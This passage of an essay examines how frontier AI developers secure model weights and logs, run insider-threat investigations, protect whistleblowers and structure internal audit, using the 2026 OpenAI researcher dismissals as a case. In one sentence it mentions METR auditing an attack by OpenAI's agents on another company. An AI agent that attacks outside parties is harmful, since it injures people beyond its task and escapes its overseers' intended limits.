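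RAND designed these levels mainly against thieves, but its list of possible attacks includes cases in which some or all of a company's executives knowingly give an outsider access. At the fourth level, staff should know how to go outside the company, for example to the FBI, to report suspected illegitimate access that involves a senior official. The third level is weaker in this respect because one of the people who approve a copy of the weights must be a senior executive, such as the chief information security officer, who usually answers to the chief executive.

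The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A smaller group makes each person's actions easier to review. But if the chief executive picks the group, making it smaller also leaves fewer people who might notice what the executive does.

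Others have since built on RAND's levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI developers, are working on a standard for the highest level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. In a later report, RAND extended its own framework to the techniques and design knowledge behind the models. These are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and an access log cannot record an executive explaining a training method in person.

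### What developers publish

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading developers at roughly RAND's third level, with some measures from the fourth. Its clearest examples come from Anthropic, whose February 2026 Risk Report describes limits on how fast data can leave the company's network and a rule that only approved software may run. The report also publicly lists internal models, but it groups them under their parent models' names instead of listing each version. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out where the company wants its security to be in about a year. The post found less detail from OpenAI, whose Preparedness Framework requires additional safeguards during development for models at its "Critical" level of capability.

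These measures could slow down an executive who was stealing weights. But to judge whether the logs are safe from him, an outsider would need to know who can exempt an account from logging, how many approvals that takes, who appoints the approvers, and whether anyone outside the company holds a copy of the logs. Developers could publish this without helping a thief much, because it describes people's authority rather than the network's layout.

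Outsiders have some reason to want more than assurances. According to the same post, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given to a contractor, without needing to steal the weights.

### What a sound log can miss

A hash chain proves that nobody has altered the entries in a log, but the log can still be very incomplete, because an event that the system never recorded leaves no gap in the chain. For example, the log might not show that an executive had used an assistant's account, photographed a screen or given an order in the corridor.

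Comparing separate records can reveal some missing or altered entries. If the network equipment shows that a terabyte left a server but the storage log shows no copy, one of those records is wrong. NIST suggests a similar comparison between computer logs and door records, which might show that an account was active in an office while its owner was elsewhere. The comparison works best when different people run the two systems, because an executive would then have to get both altered or switched off.

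Logs are also useless if nobody reads them. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on records of decisions by AI systems, cautions that logging can support oversight but is not itself oversight. In the hourly summaries example, the custodian has to compare each summary with the previous one, and somebody has to act when they do not match. Auditors should test whether this happens.

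A complete log is also easier to misuse against staff. It would show which researcher asked a model to help draft a complaint, and tamper evidence would make that record hard to dispute. Tamper evidence would also prevent an executive from inventing an old entry to incriminate a critic, but an executive who could search the log could look for real entries to use instead.

The company should therefore also log searches of the log. Each entry would record who asked for the search, why, and for which case, and the next summary would include it. An executive who had the security team look for a journalist's source would leave a record that he could not remove. This would not stop someone from searching under a false reason, and the rules on who may open an inquiry matter more. NIST also mentions combining logs with sensitive personnel records, such as those about harassment, but says that organisations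 generally do this only when they suspect particular people, and that they take legal advice first.

Each additional person who can read the full log raises the risk of a leak. If each reader independently had a 1% chance of leaking something from it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 5% with five readers and about 26% with thirty. The 1% is invented, but a security team with nothing to hide might still resist giving directors, auditors and outside custodians full access because of this added risk.

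Most of these readers do not need full access. A custodian can check summaries without seeing any entries. An auditor can ask for proof of particular entries. A director who wants to know whether anyone has exempted an executive's account needs only the record of changes to the settings. What researchers typed could stay encrypted inside the company until several custodians agree to open it for a named case. Investigators would sometimes wait a day for a signature, which is slower than giving a few trusted people access to everything, but the delay seems reasonable for records this sensitive.

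## Insider-threat programmes and who directs them

An insider-threat programme uses access logs and other records to make decisions about people, who can lose their jobs or face prosecution as a result. OpenAI handled two suspected insider cases in the same week in the autumn of 2026, and they proceeded very differently. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), company staff found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room on about 30 September. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. The allegations are unproven, and his lawyer denies any foreign plot.

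That same week, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A week earlier, the company's investigators had asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Prosecutors and a court will examine the evidence about the recorder, but OpenAI itself opened the inquiry into the researchers, weighed the evidence and chose the penalty.

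### Six decisions about a person

A programme has six stages, and someone has to make a decision at each.

| Stage | The decision | If the chief executive makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Which systems, messages and devices the programme covers | He can leave out his own office or add staff chats with outsiders |
| Alert | What counts as suspicious | He can exempt his allies or make contact with journalists a warning sign |
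| Triage | Which alerts deserve a closer look | An ally's alert closes as routine, and a critic's goes forward |
| Inquiry | Whether to open a case, and what investigators may search | He can block a case or widen one until it finds something |
| Referral | Whether the board, a regulator or the police should know | He can keep a crime inside the company or report a critic to the police |
| Sanction | What the penalty should be | An ally gets a warning for a breach that costs a critic her job |

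Data collection can fail without anyone wanting to hide anything. In *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, five unnamed people said OpenAI staff had warned company leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. If the five are right, a programme can miss a great deal because executives do not want to slow down research.

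Collecting more data is risky too, because a store of everyone's messages is an attractive target. In late October 2026, a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached workplace chat channels where staff discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records.

At triage, someone decides which innocent explanations to accept without checking them. A large download may well be ordinary work, whether an executive's friend or a critic made it. If only the critic has to prove that, the programme is already treating them differently.

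An inquiry can also change direction. The three researchers' case started with a search for the source of an article about OpenAI's Astra model. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the reasons they say the company gave them. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside research organisation. He had been the technical contact for METR's audit of an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email.

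OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. Investigators looking for one breach may well find another, so a change in the stated reason does not show that the first reason was a pretext. But an executive who wants to remove a critic could keep an inquiry open until it finds some breach.

Wang's account also shows that an investigation's findings can depend on which records the investigators consult. She said that the company had given her access to the recruiting email account, and that she had asked the IT department to remove her access but nobody did. An access log would show that she opened an email, but only the IT department's records would show whether she had made that request.

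When a company refers a case to the police, it brings in people whom the chief executive cannot dismiss. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology. Prosecutors had to persuade the jury, and the defence could challenge their evidence. An employee dismissed after an internal inquiry may never get a comparable hearing.

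### Eleven innocent people in twelve

Even good detection software mostly flags innocent people, because there are so many more of them. Imagine a company with 5,000 staff, of whom five are stealing or sabotaging something. Its software flags 90% of offenders and 1% of everyone else:

0.90 × 5 = 4.5 true alerts

0.01 × 4,995 = 49.95, or about 50 false alerts

About 50 of the 54.5 people flagged, or eleven in twelve, are innocent. The inputs are invented, but the same problem arises wherever offenders are rare. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about five false alerts alongside the 4.5 true ones, and stricter criteria for flagging people usually miss more offenders.

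The company may have time to investigate only ten of these people thoroughly. If it picked them at random, it would expect to find fewer than one offender (10 × 4.5 ÷ 54.5 = 0.83). The investigators therefore have to use their judgement, which gives whoever directs them wide discretion. A chief executive who chose the ten could include every critic among the 54. Because each file would begin with a genuine alert, an auditor who read the files one at a time might find nothing wrong.

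An executive might not have to wait long for the software to flag a critic. If the software runs the test every month and has a random false-alarm rate of 1%, an innocent employee has about an 11% chance of at least one false alert in a year (1 − 0.99¹²). In a group of twenty critics, the chance that at least one is flagged in a year is about 91%.

Alert rules can also concentrate false alarms on particular people. Suppose that a hundred employees, 2% of the staff, work with outside safety groups, and a new rule treats such contact as a warning sign. The software now falsely flags 20% of them but only about 0.6% of everyone else. The company still gets about 50 false alerts, so a director who saw only the overall false-alarm rate would see little change and miss that those hundred employees now account for about 40% of the false alerts.

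### What outsiders know about developers' programmes

MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers* described an OpenAI job advertisement for an investigator who would combine data from several sources to find insider threats and work discreetly with the legal and human resources departments. Zafar's 2025 article *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had dismissed some members of its insider-risk team. OpenAI confirmed this and said that it needed to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew. That reason is plausible, and nothing public suggests that the team had upset an executive, but outsiders could not tell from OpenAI's statement whether it had.

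OpenAI has also said that it used its own AI product to work out who had planted the recorder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). A court filing that Reuters described alleges that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Records of how staff use AI can help a legitimate investigation.

Other claims rest on anonymous sources. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had begun "tenting" projects, meaning only people admitted to a project can see its code and data or discuss it. The same report described fingerprint checks for sensitive labs and a rule that blocks unapproved internet connections. By contrast, Reuters's sources said that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see details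 of many projects. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. Both accounts could be accurate if tenting covers only some projects.

Tenting shortens the list of suspects after a leak but, like any small access list, it also leaves fewer colleagues who could notice wrongdoing.

The claim about AI-assisted leak hunting has the weakest sourcing. In February 2026 The Information cited one unnamed person who said that OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT to find leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the team reportedly gives the system a news article, and the system searches internal documents, Slack messages and email for the same information, then lists the files or channels that contained it and who had access to them. It is unclear whether this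 has caught anyone. OpenAI's later statement about the recorder makes it more believable that the company uses AI to investigate staff, but does not confirm that this tool exists.

OpenAI's reporting lines are only partly public. Its chief information security officer is Dane Stuckey. Two of Reuters's unnamed sources said Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, recently took charge of an effort to secure internal systems, and one of them said he had moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work. OpenAI does not appear to have said who directs the "global security investigations team" that questioned the researchers, or who approved the inquiry. Korbak said he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with the head of safety, but that does not show who decided to dismiss him.

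Less information is public about the other developers. The Google trial shows that the company faced a serious insider case, but not who directed its internal inquiry. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, and told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. There has been less reporting of this kind on Meta and xAI, perhaps because fewer people there have spoken to journalists, so its absence is weak evidence of how closely either company monitors its staff or who directs the monitoring.

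### Leakers and whistleblowers

A whistleblower who reports a danger and an employee who leaks product plans may both open an internal document, copy part of it and message someone outside the company from a private phone. An investigator often has to read the message to tell them apart, and by then the whistleblower has lost her anonymity.

The reported ChatGPT tool would make this problem worse. If 40 people had access to a document and one leaked it, the tool would list 39 innocent people alongside the leaker. Some of those 39 might have complained about the same danger through proper channels. The tool would work equally well on an article that exposed misconduct by the chief executive, who would have an obvious reason to ask for the list. At Barclays, the chief executive personally tried to have the author of an anonymous letter identified.

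Investigators also have to interpret the precautions that people take. Balesni and Korbak said that OpenAI's leaders cited the pair's use of disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, as one reason for dismissing them. Korbak called such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI said that it had not approved Signal for this work, but that the pair's use of it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Deleting messages can hide a leak, but it can also protect secrets if someone steals a phone. Investigators who treat deleted messages as proof of guilt will probably catch careful people as well as dishonest ones.

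The three researchers wrote an open letter about the effect on their former colleagues. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their concern that staff had become "afraid to speak". According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders replied that they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that they forgive good-faith mistakes. They also said the inquiry had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not explain it publicly.

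Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether the dismissals were fair. But if nobody knows what the three did wrong, even fair dismissals can frighten other staff into avoiding conversations that the rules allow. A written list like Anthropic's, which tells staff what they must not share with METR, reduces this problem. It also makes it harder for an executive to decide afterwards that a conversation was forbidden.

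### What the law and company policies protect

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report violations of the law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain that these laws often fail to help AI staff because the dangers that worry them may not yet be illegal. In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The law offered him little protection, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

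Retaliation is also hard to prove, since the employer usually holds the records that could settle a dispute. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies.

According to The Information, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the EU's AI Act both specifically bar AI companies from retaliating against employees who report wrongdoing. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Narrow eligibility could matter a great deal for insider-threat programmes. If a chief executive orders an analyst to drop an alert,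 the analyst may be the only witness, and she would have little protection if the law covered only other kinds of staff.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current and former employees as well as independent contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect reports of two kinds of problem:

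- **Security vulnerabilities**, meaning failures that could let someone steal or hack AI technology, or let a foreign entity acquire it.
- **AI violations**, which include breaches of federal law on AI and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety.

A whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief that the problem fell into one of these groups. An order to ignore the chief executive copying model weights would probably count as a security vulnerability. An order to search a critic's messages fits less easily, because it might neither endanger technology nor break a federal law on AI. The bill might therefore give more protection to an analyst who reported an order to ignore wrongdoing than to one who reported an order to misuse the programme.

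Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that another proposal in Congress, a House package, would move frontier safety rules in California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to the office of one of its authors. If Congress replaced SB 53 without adding its own whistleblower protections, AI staff could lose some of the ones they have. The prospects changed again in November, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the party as eager to investigate technology companies but still unsure how to organise its work on AI. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced.

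Company policies could fill some of the gaps. The Information reported that OpenAI had updated its policy on whistleblower complaints after Anthropic took similar steps, and suggested this might push other developers to do the same. Both companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group founded in Berlin, asked AI companies to publish their policies, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

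A promise not to retaliate is of limited use if the chief executive's staff receive the complaint and can find out who sent it. A good policy would therefore let employees send complaints directly to an independent director or an outside body. It would also bar the security team from reading those complaints, or searching for their authors, without approval from someone the chief executive does not control.

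### Rules for opening an inquiry

The simplest safeguard is to log the grounds for an inquiry before it begins. A useful entry might record that an account copied thirty documents on model design to a private drive on 4 March, that the employee's project had ended in January, and that investigators want to read the account's file transfers from 1 to 10 March. It should also name the person who asked for the inquiry. To widen the search, investigators would have to add an entry with new grounds.

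The company should store these entries in a tamper-evident log. If a dismissed employee later alleges retaliation, a court or director could compare the date of the entry with the date of her complaint. An executive could still invent a reason, but he would have to do it before knowing what the search would find.

A company should normally give an employee a written explanation before dismissing them. The three OpenAI researchers say they never received one about the information they allegedly mishandled. If a company needs to withhold some details to protect secrets or a witness, it could give the full explanation to a reviewer and a shorter one to the employee.

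A second person, outside the security team, should approve each inquiry. An outside employment lawyer, from a small rota that the board's audit committee appoints and pays, might be a better choice than the company's chief lawyer or chief audit executive. The chief lawyer usually reports to the chief executive. The chief audit executive is more independent but could not impartially audit their own decisions. If triage left fifteen cases a year and each approval took two hours, the lawyers would spend thirty hours a year on this work.

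When an alert concerns the chief executive, his direct reports, their assistants or the security team, the monitoring system should send it to the audit committee and an outside lawyer at the same time as to the analyst. The head of security could then investigate but could not close the case alone. Testing fifty of these people's accounts each month, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would produce about six false alerts a year, which even part-time directors could manage.

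The same route should apply when an executive wants to find the source of a story about himself. Any director involved in the events should stay out of the case, though this could be difficult in practice. The three OpenAI researchers wrote that their outside contacts were "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". If so, those board members would be witnesses and should not review the dismissals.

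Logged searches make these rules easier to enforce. The search tool could require an open case number and restrict each query to the people and dates in the written grounds. A tool for tracing leaks could first show only how many people had access to a document, and reveal their names after the second person approved. If three hundred people had access, investigators might decide the list was too long to justify reading anyone's messages.

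Finally, the board should review the programme every few months, including the cases that analysts closed. Directors should see how alerts and inquiries are distributed across teams, which would reveal a rule that concentrated 40% of false alerts on 2% of the staff. They should also read a sample of complete files, chosen by someone outside security, and check how many inquiries began shortly after an employee raised a concern. These reviews may come too late for someone who has already lost her job, so the board could require an independent review before the company dismisses anyone who has recently made a protected complaint, while still allowing the company to suspend that person's access on full pay.

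### Speed in a real theft

The main objection to these rules is that they could slow the response to a real theft. But the head of security could still cut off an account immediately and alone, with an automatic notice to the second approver. Reading the person's private messages or dismissing her can usually wait a few hours.

An executive could also misuse emergency powers, for example by having a researcher locked out the day before she was due to brief a director. An emergency suspension should therefore expire after a short period, such as 72 hours, unless the second approver extends it, and the employee should still be able to contact the board. Investigators could preserve copies of her files during that time without reading them.

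The recorder case suggests that many inquiries could tolerate a short delay. OpenAI found the device about two days after someone installed it. Mint's *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that on 5 October Alfozan allegedly entered the room to retrieve it, and that an unattended bag of his held a similar device. The arrest came four days later. Waiting a day for a second person to approve the inquiry would have used one of the nine days between discovery and arrest. Other cases could move much faster, especially if someone were copying files rather than recording meetings.

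A second approver could also make the wrong decision. If the company in the earlier example had five offenders every year and the approver wrongly refused 5% of justified inquiries, the approver would block an inquiry into a real offender about once every four and a half years (0.05 × 4.5 = 0.225 a year). Letting the head of security appeal a refusal to another member of the rota would make such mistakes much rarer.

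## Internal audit and its reporting line

Rules for opening an inquiry help only if people follow them, and a head of security is badly placed to check whether her own team does. An internal auditor can compare the closed cases with the logs and tell the board what went wrong, provided no executive can stop the audit. Whether an executive can stop it depends largely on who approves the auditor's plan and budget, sets the auditor's pay and can dismiss the auditor.

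### What the standards give the board

Under the IIA's 2024 standards, every internal audit function needs a charter that sets out what the auditors may examine and whom they report to. The chief audit executive drafts it and discusses it with senior management, and the board approves it. A charter can cover the whole company or only part of it. If it mentions only financial controls, a chief executive could argue that leak inquiries fall outside it. That argument would be harder to make if the charter named the insider-threat programme and the executive offices.

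The auditors should also have unrestricted access to the data, records, people and premises they need. The board has to arrange this with senior management, so in practice auditors may depend on the people they are auditing. If an auditor has to ask the security team for a list of closed alerts, the team decides when to send it and what to include. A read-only account on the alert system would let the auditor get the list directly.

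The board has more power over some decisions than others:

| Decision | The board's part | Senior management's part |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Approves it | Comments on the draft |
| Audit plan and budget | Approves them | Helps to provide the resources |
| Appointing or dismissing the chief audit executive | Authorises it | Gives its views |
| The chief audit executive's pay and performance review | Gives its views | Runs the process |
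| Private meetings with the chief audit executive | Holds them at least once a year | Normally hears what they covered, unless they concern a senior manager's misconduct |

Pay is the weak point, because a chief executive who cannot dismiss the auditor may still be able to reduce the auditor's bonus after an unwelcome report. To prevent this, a board could go further than the standards and set the auditor's pay itself.

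The standards also let a company drop one of these conditions if the board and senior management convince the chief audit executive that it is unnecessary. The chief audit executive must then record the reasons and what will replace it. A chief audit executive who disagrees can record that the audit function does not meet the standards and show this to the outside assessor who reviews the function. The assessor must send the full results directly to the board, which makes them hard for an executive to edit. But the standards require this review only once every five years, which is a long time at a company that releases several models a year.

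### One finding under two reporting lines

Miller, who studied political pressure in internal auditing for the IIA's research foundation, describes a case in slides on the subject. During a routine check of officers' expenses at a large listed company, auditors found that a newly promoted officer had been doctoring receipts and charging personal items to the company. The questions that followed included whether dismissing the officer would make the chief executive look bad.

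A finding about staff monitoring could raise the same kind of question. Suppose an internal auditor at a frontier developer discovers that the finance chief's account has been exempt from download alerts for eight months, with no recorded reason. In that time, the account copied several hundred files from a research project in which she had no role. She may have needed them to estimate costs, but nobody asked.

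If the chief audit executive reports to the finance chief for all purposes, she can stop this finding at almost every stage:

- **Planning.** She can postpone the review of alert exemptions until next year.
- **Fieldwork.** She can tell the auditors that the security team is too busy to supply the records.
- **Drafting.** She can have the finding reworded as a minor gap in paperwork.
- **Reporting.** She can leave it out of the summary that goes to the board.
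- **Follow-up.** She can close the matter by adding a reason for the exemption afterwards.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) gives an example of impaired independence in which a chief audit executive reports to the finance chief and also audits the treasury department, which the finance chief runs. At WorldCom, the head of internal audit reported day to day to the finance chief, who was directing an accounting fraud.

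Now suppose the chief audit executive reports functionally to the board's audit committee and administratively to the chief executive. The finance chief cannot remove the review from the audit plan, because the board approved the plan. If she delays handing over records, the chief audit executive must report the delay to the board as a possible threat to the function's independence. She will probably still see a draft, since auditors usually let managers correct factual errors. But if she disputes the finding, the auditor can send the committee both the finding and her reply.

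The finding could still have no effect. Miller describes an executive who swayed the conclusion by giving the chief executive and the board his own version of events before the auditor could present the results. In another case, a chief executive refused to meet the auditor, on legal advice, to avoid having direct knowledge of the problem. A third auditor went to the board against an executive's wishes and was then excluded from important meetings.

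The reporting line to the board is weakest when a finding concerns the chief executive. The IIA warns internal auditors against auditing an activity run by their administrative superior, but its example leaves out chief executives, presumably because every activity in a company falls under them. A developer could add its own rule that findings about the chief executive go to the audit committee chair before any manager sees a draft. This rule would protect the findings only if the chair did not also depend on the chief executive.

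### How often executives put pressure on auditors

Orders to change findings appear to be common. Miller and Larry Rittenberg, an accounting professor, surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit in North America. Nearly 55% said they had been ordered at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and about 49% said they had been ordered to stay out of high-risk areas, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015).

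Nearly 32% had been ordered to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone. This is unusually direct evidence of misuse, and it suggests that safeguards for audit independence also have to protect staff from the auditors. An executive who wanted to dismiss a critic could use an auditor with unrestricted access to records to find a reason.

Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* reports on a larger survey, from early 2015, of 14,518 people in 166 countries. About 23% said that someone had directed them to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed was valid. According to Accounting Today's *Internal auditors confront ethical pressures*, 29% of chief audit executives had felt such pressure, compared with 20% of staff auditors. However, 14% of staff auditors declined to answer, compared with 5% of chief audit executives. If everyone who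 declined had felt pressure, the figure for both groups would be 34%.

In that survey, 87% of the chief audit executives who reported pressure said it came from the chief executive, the finance chief or the head of operations. But 18% named the board or its audit committee, so reporting to the board does not entirely remove the problem. Among the auditors who had resisted, 33% had been left out of meetings and 18% had lost opportunities, while only 4% had suffered budget cuts and 1% a pay cut. A board that controls the auditor's dismissal and budget might not notice that the auditor was being left out of meetings. These figures may understate the harshest retaliation, because auditors who lost their jobs may have left the profession before the survey.

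The surveys also do not show how many auditors obeyed the instructions they reported. Some of the instructions may have been reasonable, since auditors can get facts wrong. Auditors who had been pressured may have been more likely to respond, which would inflate the numbers. The numbers could also be too low, because an auditor who already shared the chief executive's views might never need an instruction and would report no pressure.

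Miller's 23 interviews with people at large companies and public bodies help explain this last possibility. The aggravating factors she lists include a weak audit committee, a poor relationship between its chair and the auditor, and employees gradually coming to accept whatever their colleagues treat as normal. An auditor who has spent ten years trying to be a good colleague to the executives may sincerely believe that a finding about one of them is too small for the board.

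It is harder to say how much a better reporting line would help. Companies whose auditors report to the board may also have more honest executives, so comparing them with other companies could exaggerate the benefit. A fairer test would give auditors the same evidence and vary only who decided their pay and promotion.

Most North American companies already have the recommended functional line. Morrison's *Internal Audit Function* (2026) summarises a late-2025 survey of 373 heads of internal audit, most of whom reported functionally to the board, usually through the audit committee. Their administrative lines varied considerably. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit Is Being Asked to Do More with Less* (2026) reports that the share of audit functions with budget cuts rose from 11% in 2024 to 19% in 2025. A retaliatory cut would be easier to disguise when cuts are more common.

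### Schuett's case for internal auditors at AI developers

Schuett argues that AI developers should adopt internal audit partly because the people who manage risks have reasons to judge their own work leniently. Researchers who build a model often help evaluate it, and they usually want to release it soon. An auditor could attend discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. Developers have also promised in their safety frameworks to pause if their safeguards are inadequate. Since a pause would be very expensive, everyone involved has an incentive to find the safeguards adequate, and an auditor could check whether they are.

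Schuett also thinks that auditors would keep directors better informed. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, its members reportedly felt he had withheld important information from them. Schuett uses the case to show how much can depend on what directors do not know, though he does not claim that internal auditors would have changed what happened.

Internal audit could also receive whistleblower complaints. An engineer who does not trust her manager might trust an auditor who reports to the board, and the sensitive details would stay inside the company. This would work only if the security team could not read the auditor's files.

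Schuett acknowledges three limits. The most immediate is that auditors take up senior researchers' time and may delay decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit could have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the risk assessment. He argues that such a delay might benefit the developer, since a rushed release can harm it. Audits of staff monitoring should cause less delay because a release rarely has to wait for them. But an executive who wanted to avoid scrutiny could cite the disruption as a reason to narrow the audit.

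The most important limit here is that senior management may capture internal audit. Schuett proposes adding external auditors, independent teams that attack the company's systems, and ethics boards. He does not think this risk is a reason to do without internal audit. The earlier calculation, though its figures are invented, supports him, because a check that an executive might disable still catches some abuses, though far fewer than one the executive cannot disable.

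The benefits also depend on the auditors' ability, and few people know both AI and auditing. Schuett suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. A lack of technical skill can make capture easier, because an auditor who cannot read the alert rules has to ask a security engineer what they do and will probably believe the answer.

In 2024, Schuett could find no frontier developer with an internal audit function, and he saw no public sign of a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. He cautioned that developers might have had such structures privately or under other names. Gomez, Buick and colleagues described a similar situation at the end of 2025 in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Developers commissioned outside tests of their models and held security certificates, but there was little evidence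 that anyone provided assurance on their governance or on whether they followed their safety frameworks.

It is unclear which developers have internal auditors today. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to listed companies, where Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard, so their parent companies very probably have internal auditors. But those auditors may never have examined who can read model weights. The White House accord calls for an internal team, but that team will not be internal audit in Schuett's sense if it reports to an executive. A published internal audit charter would be better evidence, as would a job advertisement for a head of internal audit reporting to the audit committee.

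### Design choices that affect capture

Gomez and colleagues set out the main choices a developer faces in creating an audit function. They do so partly to help companies meet a duty in the EU's code of practice to assign responsibility for assurance. They weigh audit quality against cost, security and disruption. Several of the choices also affect how easily an executive could capture the function.

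AI developers can be audited at three levels. Model-level audits examine what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. System-level audits cover the surrounding controls, including access, logging and incident response. Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions, who can override them and what the board is told. Each successive level costs less to audit, and its findings stay current for longer.

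Staff monitoring needs both system-level and governance-level audits. Gomez and colleagues point to Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies but left known weaknesses unrepaired before its 2017 data breach. In the finance chief's case, an auditor who looked only at governance might find an excellent policy on alert exemptions and never learn that her account had bypassed it, while one who looked only at the system might find the exemption but not ask who had the authority to grant it.

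#### Who employs the auditors

In-house auditors know the company well and can work with secret material without sending it outside the company. Gomez and colleagues note that outsiders may doubt the audit's independence because the company is assessing itself. If the auditors come from the safety or security team, they may also be checking controls they helped design.

An outsourced auditor can also depend on management, even though it looks more independent. The audit firm may also sell the developer advice or software. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year for auditing a developer and $4 million for advising it. If its auditors offend the chief executive, the firm could lose $5 million a year. Even a firm that does no other work for the developer wants its contract renewed, and a chief executive who decides on renewal has much the same power over the firm as over an employee. Outside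 auditors also know less about the company's systems, so they rely more on managers to tell them which records exist.

The audit committee could reduce this dependence by choosing the firm, approving its fees, deciding on renewal and barring it from other work for the company. A fixed term of several years would also help, because the firm would not have to worry about renewal every time it reported a problem.

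Gomez and colleagues prefer a shared arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. The specialists can see whether their findings reach the board, which makes it riskier to suppress them. But if the company lets only the chief audit executive see the most sensitive material, an executive who gained control over that person could mislead the specialists too. The specialists should therefore be able to contact the audit committee directly.

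A company can change who does its internal audit work as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outside firms, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

#### When audits take place

Companies typically audit high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three years. Whoever assigns these ratings therefore has considerable power. If an executive persuades the auditors that the executive offices are low-risk, those offices may go unaudited for three years.

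Gomez and colleagues recommend that developers revise their audit plans during the year, because their risks change quickly. They also describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks and can start without waiting for the annual plan. Unscheduled reviews make it harder for an executive to tidy up in advance. But an executive could also request one to investigate a critic. Nearly a third of the heads of audit in the 2015 survey had experienced this. Any unscheduled audit that an executive requests should therefore require the audit committee's approval, and the committee should see the reasons in writing.

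Continuous auditing uses software to test controls all the time, so it could report a new alert exemption on the day someone created it. Gomez and colleagues point out that the software itself needs checking. If security engineers maintain it, they can change the test meant to catch them.

#### What the auditors may see

The conclusions an auditor can reach depend on the evidence. Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends, and procedures show how its controls should work. Auditors need interviews and incident records to learn whether people follow those procedures, and logs, settings and sometimes code to test automated controls. If they have too little evidence, they can offer only "limited assurance", which is weaker than the "reasonable assurance" an audit normally aims for.

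An executive could exploit this by refusing access on security grounds. The auditor would then report that evidence was limited, where they might otherwise have reported a finding. Directors who read that caveat should ask who refused access and why.

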